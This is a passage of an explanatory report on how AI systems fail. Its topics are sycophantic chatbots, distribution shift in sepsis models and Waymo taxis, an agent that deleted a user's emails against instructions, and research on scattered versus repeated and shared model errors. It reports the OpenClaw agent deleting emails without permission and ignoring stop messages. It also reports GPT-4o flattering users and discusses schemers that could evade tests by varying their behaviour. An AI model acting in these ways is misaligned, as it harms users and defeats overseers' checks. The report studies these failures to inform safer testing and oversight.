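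Sycophantic chatbots differ from human flatterers most in how long they can keep flattering, how many people they reach and how uniformly they behave. A friend who always agrees eventually gets tired, goes home or has problems of their own, while a chatbot can reply at any hour for months. Few people have ever been surrounded by flatterers, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Someone who doubts one friend's praise can ask another friend with different opinions, but the same chatbot will tend to flatter them in a new conversation too.

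A single update can also make a chatbot's advice worse for all its users within two days. Human manners could not change that quickly for so many people. Because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, it could also restore the old version for everyone in about a day. But restoring the model could not undo any impulsive decision a user had made before then, or any decision not to apologize.

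## Incident records of systems in unfamiliar conditions

A chatbot can pass a short safety test and still handle a very long conversation badly. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which it is used. Records from hospitals, roads and one person's email account show the effects of such differences outside the laboratory. People also make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, so the comparison with human error depends on whether a system detects that something is unusual, gets help, and fails alone or along with many others.

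### Two forms of distribution shift

Let *x* be what a model receives, such as a patient's test results, and let *y* be the outcome it predicts, such as whether the patient has a disease. The probability of seeing a given *x* and *y* together has two parts:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*).

Under covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes. Inputs that were rare in training become more common, but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. This can happen when a hospital starts admitting many more elderly patients. Under concept shift, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same input goes with a different outcome. If doctors used to order a certain blood test only for patients who looked ill and now order it for everyone, the order no longer indicates illness.

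Developers can also create a shift themselves, as in model collapse, where each generation's training data drift further from the original.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that predicts the answer in its training data but not elsewhere. If most of the pneumonia X-rays in a collection come from one hospital, a model may learn to recognise that hospital's scanner instead of the disease. Developers usually test a model on examples set aside from the same collection, where the scanner still predicts the answer, so the test doesn't expose the shortcut.

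Suppose *x*₁ stands for signs of disease in the lung and *x*₂ for the type of scanner. Each is +1 or −1, and in the training data both always match the diagnosis. A model computes

score = *a* × *x*₁ + *b* × *x*₂.

Every model with *a* + *b* = 1 gets every training and test example exactly right. At a new hospital, a sick patient may have *x*₁ = +1 and *x*₂ = −1, which gives a score of *a* − *b*. A model with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 gives +0.8 and is still correct, but one with the weights swapped gives −0.8 and misses the disease.

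D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained groups of models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The models in a group did about equally well on the standard test but differed much more on harder tests, such as those using pixelated photographs or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. A developer who picks the model with the best test score may therefore be choosing almost at random among models that will behave differently in use.

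### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from Epic, a health records software company, to warn them of it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model scored a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than one without 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

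At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. That share also depends on how common sepsis is. The model flagged 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of those without. On a ward where 2% of patients had sepsis, the share of correct alerts would be

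(0.02 × 0.33) / (0.02 × 0.33 + 0.98 × 0.17) ≈ 4%.

Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found signs that a sepsis model relied on a shortcut. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time across predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect an infection, so the model had apparently learned to detect the doctors' suspicion. This works well on old records but gives doctors little warning of cases they have not already noticed.

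Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training reduces the differences between hospitals, but it cannot by itself remove a shortcut that also works in the local records.

### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

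The problem was the number of requests arriving at once, not any single dark traffic light. Suppose the remote staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour. If 800 cars each send one request an hour, every car gets a prompt answer. If each sends two, the queue grows by 400 an hour, and after two hours a new request waits 40 minutes.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the area affected by the December power outage, and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it. City officials said at a March hearing that people had to move more than 60 cars by hand (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A stalled car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called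 Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking remote staff. This shortens the queue of requests but removes a human check from those crossings. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". On his view, a better fix might be adding remote staff or taking the cars off the road earlier. Stanford CIS, an internet law and policy centre, adds that some of the stalled taxis were blocking one another. Remote workers who deal with each car separately may be unable to clear such a jam.

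### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars' feature for keeping out of the way of buses had not caused this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and moved on to clear the way.

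One part of the software had begun to send different inputs to another part, although the buses had not changed. All 3,067 of Waymo's driverless vehicles with this software had the defect. Waymo updated them between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The incidents continued, and at least one had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

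In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the repair had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. NHTSA has not reached a conclusion. The repair may have been inadequate, or it may have fixed one cause and left others, such as wrong answers from remote workers.

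### Floods, roadworks and a stopped fleet

On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles. The company had no final repair at the time, so it restricted where and in what weather the cars could drive.

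Closed freeway lanes have been harder to deal with. In April, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company suspended freeway driving, updated 3,871 vehicles and resumed in late June. By November it had issued another recall, for 4,488 vehicles, after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the cars were again off the freeways while Waymo worked on a repair.

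The clearest case of a fleet failing together occurred in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. More than 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu froze at the same time, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Police blamed a "system failure", but Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the cause was still under investigation. The failure may have been an ordinary breakdown rather than a response to unfamiliar conditions.

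### An agent that lost an instruction

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that can act by itself, for instance by running programs or managing email. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, a process called context compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction that exists nowhere else, the agent loses it.

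In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw apparently began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, against her instructions. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she explained that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. She sent three messages telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and stopped it.

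The system had worked correctly with the test inbox for weeks, according to Goldman (2026). But the inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so longer testing on it would not have exposed the fault.

Experiments support Yue's explanation. In a controlled test in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a summary dropped the instruction "Don't act until I tell you to", and the agent then deleted ten emails without approval. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran 1,323 episodes with seven models that had to follow rules such as a company's policies. The models never broke a rule while it was still in view, but they did so in 30% of cases after compaction. When the rule survived in the summary, the rate was 0%, and when it did not, the rate was 38%. If these figures describe the same episodes, the summaries dropped the rule about

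0.30 / 0.38 ≈ 79%

of the time. The increase in violations was 8.3 times as large for a company's own policies as for basic safety rules.

Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the problem. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that compaction hardly changed the task scores of models that can take in a million tokens. But in records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can therefore finish the job and score well after losing the limits its user set.

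One repair is to copy the rules into the new context word for word. Chen found that this brought violations back to 0% and took only about 47 tokens, though it did not work in every situation. It might have preserved Yue's instruction, but the loss of that instruction does not explain why the messages she sent after the deletions began had no effect. Perhaps the software held them until the model had finished its current job.

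### Separating the causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as the task, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term "cognitive error" describes behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

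The framework is meant for agents, but much of it also fits driverless cars:

| Incident | System | Context | Cognitive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted emails | Summary left out an instruction | Very large inbox, and a tool that could delete without approval | Deleted emails without permission and did not respond to messages to stop |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | New predictions worked badly with an older feature | Bus stopped with its signals on | Classified the car as blocking the bus |
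| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Car relied on a remote worker's answer | The answer was wrong | Drove on although the stop arms were out |
| Power cut | Cars could wait for confirmation at dark lights | Hundreds of cars needed answers at once | None obvious |

Each column suggests a different fix. For the deleted emails, developers could preserve instructions during compaction, users could withhold permission to delete, and further training could make the model more careful about actions it cannot undo. Any one of these might have prevented the deletion. The power cut shows that a fleet can fail even when each car does roughly what its designers intended.

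### How people cope with unfamiliar conditions

People make many of the same mistakes. Human drivers passed the bus in Austin, and a doctor who moves to a new hospital may misjudge patients for a while. A nurse who writes notes for the next shift may leave out an instruction, much as the summary left out Yue's. The human failures resemble the machine failures in what triggers them and sometimes in their cause, but less in their pattern.

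A doctor in a new hospital at least knows that it is new and can watch how colleagues work. The sepsis model calculated scores in Michigan as it would have anywhere else, and nothing in a score showed that it had become less reliable. A nurse puzzled by a note can telephone the colleague who wrote it, but Yue's agent had no sign that anything was missing. A system can also detect the unusual condition and still fail, as the Waymo car did when it detected the floodwater and drove on.

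The cars requested human help both at dark traffic lights in San Francisco and beside the school bus in Austin. That is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it failed in San Francisco because the answers were late and in Austin because the answer was wrong. Human drivers at a dark junction usually work out who goes first with a glance or a wave, so a power cut doesn't leave them all waiting for the same small group of people.

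Waymo's August software release put the same fault in about 3,000 cars within weeks, much as a single update made ChatGPT flatter all its users. Waymo also updated every affected car in 12 days, but updating all the cars quickly helps only if the update addresses the right cause.

News reports called Yue's agent "rogue", which suggests defiance. If her explanation is right, the agent was carrying out the task as the summary described it, and the summary would be the best evidence of what went wrong.

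### Gaps in the incident records

Companies hold much of the evidence and decide what to release. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a public meeting in January 2026, Waymo told California's regulators only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Waymo later released the totals but kept the location and length of each stop confidential. It knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city's records show at least four such incidents. The city thinks its own count is also too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency.

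The school-bus count has similar gaps. NHTSA has withheld the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo points out that it has received no citations since March, but a car can pass a bus without getting one. The first known case, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation. Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

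Most records also lack a denominator, the number of times something could have gone wrong. Twelve citations would mean a rate of 1.2% if the cars had met 1,000 stopped school buses, and 0.012% if they had met 100,000. The number of vehicles in a recall does not help, because it counts every vehicle with the faulty software, whether or not it made an error. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer says that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That is relevant to the cars' overall safety, but it doesn't show how often they pass stopped school buses.

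Even basic facts can be uncertain. Goldman reports that Yue's agent deleted her entire inbox. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which is based on a single news article, describes only an attempt to delete emails. Yue herself was unsure of the cause. In a later post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but might have missed one.

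Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include the agent's activity logs. Without these logs, databases can group different failures under the same heading. They give the example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misread a stop sign. A database could record both as collisions caused by distribution shift, although they would need different repairs.

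## Measurements of whether errors scatter or repeat

Incident reports rarely show whether a system would make the same mistake again in the same situation. Researchers can find out by giving a model the same task many times. Studies of language models have found both errors that scatter, meaning they vary between attempts, and errors that repeat. Running the model again may correct an error of the first kind, but detecting repeated errors requires a different check.

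### Bias, variance and error incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether advanced AI will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much the individual answers differ from that average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

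error incoherence = variance / error,

with both quantities added up over all the questions in a test. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same errors every time and 1 if its answers are right on average and all the error comes from scatter.

Suppose a question has four options, A to D, the correct one is A, and a model answers it ten times. Write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure error as the average squared distance from the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 0). Each wrong answer has a squared distance of 2. If the model chooses A four times and each of the others twice, the error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so

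bias² = 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48.

The remaining 0.72 is variance, and error incoherence is 0.72/1.2, or 60%. Other sets of answers give very different results:

| Ten answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
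| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The models in the two middle rows are equally accurate, but one tends to repeat the same wrong answer. The model in the last row is the most accurate and also has the highest error incoherence, which is possible because the measure describes the kind of error, not the amount. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on cross-entropy, and found similar results with the squared distances used here.

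### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench). The models also answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question.

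On all these tasks, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because its answers varied unusually widely.

Models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but the table shows that those mistakes do not necessarily scatter more. If a model goes from choosing B once in ten attempts to choosing it six times, it makes more mistakes, but its error incoherence falls from 90% to 40%.

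Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could still explain the result. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer attempts were much more incoherent.

This does not show that long reasoning causes scattered errors, because a model may write more on attempts where it is already wavering between answers. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, which supports this reading. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget helps models go back and correct their mistakes.

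Averaging several attempts also reduces scatter. With o4-mini on the science questions, averaging *E* answers cut the variance to about 1/*E* of its original size and left the bias unchanged. In the third row of the table, averaging eight answers would reduce the variance from 0.72 to 0.09 and error incoherence from 60% to 16%. Averaging works less well for actions than for answers, because an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually can't go back and try again.

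### The mixed effect of model size

Larger models made fewer errors, but their errors were not consistently more or less incoherent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, although this trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did. In their online summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent".

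A more controlled experiment gave a clearer trend. The researchers trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions:

*f*(**x**) = ½(**x** − **b**)ᵀ**A**(**x** − **b**).

The lowest point is **b**, and **A** sets how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. The models learned to predict the program's next step from its current position. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. For example, if bias² fell from 1 to 0.01 and variance from 1 to 0.1, total error would fall from 2 to 0.11, but error incoherence would rise from 50% to 91%.

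Hägele and colleagues conclude that these models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. But the smaller models' bias is poor evidence of a wrong objective. After some number of steps, they could no longer follow the correct path and stalled, which looks more like a lack of ability. All the models also chose the most probable token every time, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same task.

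The paper also includes an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, living things and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The instructions equated pursuing a single goal with not undermining oneself, so a company that skilfully pursues many goals could have ranked low for coherence.

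### From scattered errors to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained. In their example, an AI trying to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. A model could still consistently pursue a bad goal that its developers trained by mistake, so Hägele and colleagues consider research on reward hacking relatively more important.

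High error incoherence does not mean that a model is safe or ineffective. A model that fails once in a million attempts has an error incoherence of almost 100%, but that single failure could be a disaster. The researchers' position is narrower, since they say they care more about the kind of errors models make than about how often they make them.

A wrong answer is also weak evidence of a model's goals. A model that always chooses the same wrong option in a chemistry question probably has a misconception, but the measure would count both this and a harmful aim as bias. The AI safety questions come closer to measuring a model's aims, but they record its answers about what it would do, not its actions.

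Scheming is particularly hard to fit into the framework. A schemer would show up as biased if it kept causing the same harmful outcome, but it might instead answer every test question correctly and show no error. If it acted on its plan in one of every 1,000 identical runs, its error incoherence would be 99.9%. A capable schemer might also vary its behaviour on purpose, as a good rock-paper-scissors player does.

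Error incoherence may also combine at least three mechanisms. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, fail to look up something it needs to know, or weigh conflicting instructions badly. Researchers could try to separate these by repeating the important information just before the decision, then prompting the agent to ask for missing information, and seeing which errors remain. Chen's experiments on context compaction resemble the first test, because the agent stopped breaking a company's rules once they were restored to its context. If many scattered errors come from losing track of earlier information, better handling of long contexts might prevent them without changing the model's goals.

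Hägele and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Their method needs a correct answer, so it cannot measure open-ended goals or hidden aims, and they did not investigate what causes the scatter. They also divide bias into two parts:

bias = gap between behaviour and training objective + gap between training objective and developers' intentions.

The researchers believe the second gap was negligible in their tests, but where developers reward the wrong thing, they expect it to account for most of the error as models become more capable. Goblins, flattery and reward hacking all involve this gap, so the study does not show that such failures will become less systematic. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence", which the researchers later changed to "error-incoherence". The newer term makes it clearer that the measure does not cover every kind of incoherence.

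### Longer tasks and newer models

Models have since become more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report, found that public models are rapidly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. One of METR's measures is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

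This progress is consistent with the finding that errors scatter more when models reason for longer, because a model can fail less often while a growing share of its failures comes from variance. The same 50% success rate can also occur with different levels of error incoherence. A model that always fails on the same half of the tasks has an error incoherence of 0%, while a model that fails on every task half the time has an error incoherence of 50%.

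Repeated attempts at METR's tasks would help show which is closer to the truth. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, and there seems to be no published replication on models from 2026.

### Errors shared between models

Errors can also repeat across models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest studies of this, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, their wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

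Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, since accurate models will tend to agree on the right answer and the test will mark them all wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a new measure called CAPA. Error consistency, the measure used to compare people with image classifiers, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ. CAPA distinguishes between different wrong answers. It adjusts for the models' accuracies in much the same way, but measures agreement as the chance that an answer drawn from one model's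 probabilities would match one drawn from the other's.

Shared errors are a problem when one model grades another, because the grader may accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's answers to be right. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues tested nine graders and found that, even after controlling for accuracy, all nine gave higher scores to models more like themselves.

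Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently at random, this would have happened to only

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3%

of applicants. Not all of this difference represents shared mistakes, since some applicants may have been poorly qualified for the job.

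Combining models therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

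Forecasting offers a rough comparison with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. If three forecasters have equally large errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts leaves

(1 + 2*r*)/3

of the error variance. With a correlation of 0.2, as might be typical of people, averaging removes 53% of the variance. At 0.77, it removes only 15%.

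### Repeated errors in clicking on screens

An agent that operates a computer has to find the right place on the screen to click. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) gave three models 260 screenshots with an instruction for each, then ran each model again to see whether it would repeat its mistakes. Between 64% and 83% of the wrong clicks landed in nearly the same place the second time.

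They also tested an alarm that rejected a click if a second one landed more than a short distance away. The alarm caught 4 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors (17%) when the second click also came from GPT-6.1, and 14 (61%) when it came from Gemini 3.8.

Part of the difference arises because the alarm using Gemini rejected more clicks overall, 14% compared with 4%. When the researchers adjusted both alarms to reject about 7% of clicks, the one using Gemini caught 9 errors and the one using GPT-6.1 caught 6. The gap also narrowed when the models could zoom in before clicking, with Gemini catching 70% of the remaining errors and GPT-6.1 catching 50%. A different model was still the better check, but these comparisons rest on few errors.

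A second model is most useful if the system has a good way to choose between conflicting answers. In another test, on 600 screenshots, GPT-6.1 missed 13.7% of its targets when it could zoom in. A vote among three attempts reduced the miss rate to 12.7%, and a vote among three different models reduced it only slightly more, to 12.3%. When a model scored and compared the three models' suggestions, the miss rate fell to 9.3%.

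*GroundCascade* (2026) describes a system that escalates a click when its first model's two predictions disagree. Of the 117 errors that were not escalated, both predictions were wrong in 113. This figure does not apply to clicks in general, because escalating disagreements leaves behind mostly errors that repeat.

### How repeated errors weaken a second check

Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of dangerous cases. If their errors are independent, both miss

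0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of cases. But if the second checker repeats 70% of the first one's errors, both miss

0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%.

Out of 100,000 dangerous cases, 3,500 would get past both checkers, compared with 250 if their errors were independent. The second check still helps, since a single checker would miss 5,000, but someone who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of 14.

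Adding more copies of the same checker may barely help. If the repeated errors come from cases the model always gets wrong, a hundred copies would still miss about 3.5% of cases. A different model could catch some of these, but the studies of shared errors suggest it would miss others for the same reasons.

### Why some errors scatter and others repeat

For tasks that a model simply passes or fails, repetition and error incoherence are two ways of describing the same thing. Let *q* be the chance that a model fails a particular task. Measured by squared distance, its error on that task is *q* and its bias² is *q*². If attempts are independent, the chance of failing twice is also *q*². Across many tasks, the share of failures that a second attempt repeats is therefore

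Σ*q*² / Σ*q* = bias² / error = 1 − error incoherence.

A checker that repeats 70% of its errors has an error incoherence of 30%. The clicks that Shi and colleagues studied had a repetition rate of 64% to 83%, which implies an error incoherence of roughly 17% to 36%, so most of the error is bias.

The studies by Hägele et al. and Shi et al. can both be right because their tasks differ. A click requires a single decision about one image, and a model that misreads the image is likely to misread it again. In a long chain of reasoning, small random differences near the start can lead to very different conclusions. Some simple reasoning errors repeat too. In Wunderlich's car wash test, 33 models gave the wrong answer in all ten attempts, so their error incoherence on that question was 0%.

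The studies of shared errors measure whether different models give the same wrong answer. A model can give different answers on different attempts and still tend to make the same mistakes as other models. The results of Kim and colleagues therefore do not conflict with those of Hägele and colleagues, although both used MMLU questions.

These findings only partly support Baeza-Yates's claim that human errors are noisy while AI errors are systematic. The claim fits the clicking errors much better than the errors in long reasoning. Scattered errors have a close human counterpart, since people also change their minds when they work through a hard problem again. Repeated errors have one too, since a student with a misconception will make the same mistake in every exam. Humans and AI differ more clearly in how much individuals' errors overlap. If the forecasting comparison is typical, two AI models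 from different companies may share far more of their errors than two people do.

Before deciding how to check a model's work, a company can run the model twice on 1,000 tasks with known answers and count how many failures recur. If the model fails 50 tasks on the first run and only 5 of those on the second, rerunning the model would be a cheap and useful check. If it fails 40 of the 50 again, the company would do better to pay for a different model or a person to check the work, after testing that checker on the same 50 tasks.

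## What published threat models and expert surveys cover

If most published threat models describe an AI that deceives people and seeks power, companies may not think to test for repeated or shared errors. A review of academic papers on existential risk partly supports this worry. But a widely used list of AI risks covers most of the failures described so far, at least in general terms. Experts who rated the risks on that list were also concerned about risks other than AI with goals of its own.

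### Degrees of neglect

Neglect can mean several things, and they call for different responses:

- Absent: the threat model contains neither the failure nor any broader category that would include it.
- Named but untested: the threat model mentions the failure but sets no test for it and no threshold, meaning a measured level at which the developer must act, for instance by delaying a release.
- Left to ordinary reliability work: engineers look for the failure and repair it as they would any other fault, separately from work on catastrophic risk.

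OpenAI approved its GPT-4o update in April 2025 without testing it for sycophancy, although researchers had been studying the problem since at least 2023. Waymo treats its cars' driving past stopped school buses as a defect to repair through software recalls. This is ordinary reliability work, and it is not neglect if the repairs succeed.

### Papers on existential risk

An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risks from AI and concluded that the prevailing conceptions of AI in these papers are human-like and speculative.

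The three researchers searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024. Their search terms combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", and included "rogue AI" and variants of "uncontrollable AI". The search returned 233 records, 45 of them duplicates. After reading the abstracts of the other 188, the researchers kept 110 papers. They dropped 29 of these after reading them in full, and at least two researchers read each of the remaining 81.

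Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people. Some refer to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Others list the skills an AI would need to outdo people, such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Bareis and colleagues also report that a considerable proportion of the papers link the loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or similar mental states. One paper predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality.

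The search terms favoured this result. Someone writing about a rogue AI probably means an AI that defies people, whereas a paper about hundreds of hospitals relying on the same faulty model might never use the phrase. The review also left out blog posts, books and other work without peer review, although Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that such work dominates the debate. The search predated many of the incidents that would have given researchers other examples, including the GPT-4o update and the stalled taxis in San Francisco.

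Bareis and colleagues compare the rhetoric of the field they review to hype and argue that it draws attention away from present harms. Their main complaint about omissions is that the papers ignore the chips, money, politics and corporate power that any future AI would depend on. That complaint does not cover distribution shift or shared errors, so the review supports only part of the claim of neglect.

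Thinking of AI as human-like is also different from expecting it to misbehave as humans do, since an AI could deceive its developers without being conscious, and a conscious AI might not want to deceive anyone. Some papers in the collection consider causes of failure that have little to do with human wrongdoing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss reward misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Bajgar and Horenovsky start from the human rights that AI might violate, so their approach applies even to robotic cleaners and video recommendation systems.

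Threat models for human-style AI also have gaps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that most discussions of extinction from AI are vague, and that few explain step by step how today's systems could come to pose such a threat. The lack of a detailed path from machine error to catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that researchers have neglected machine error in particular.

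### A list of risks drawn from 74 frameworks

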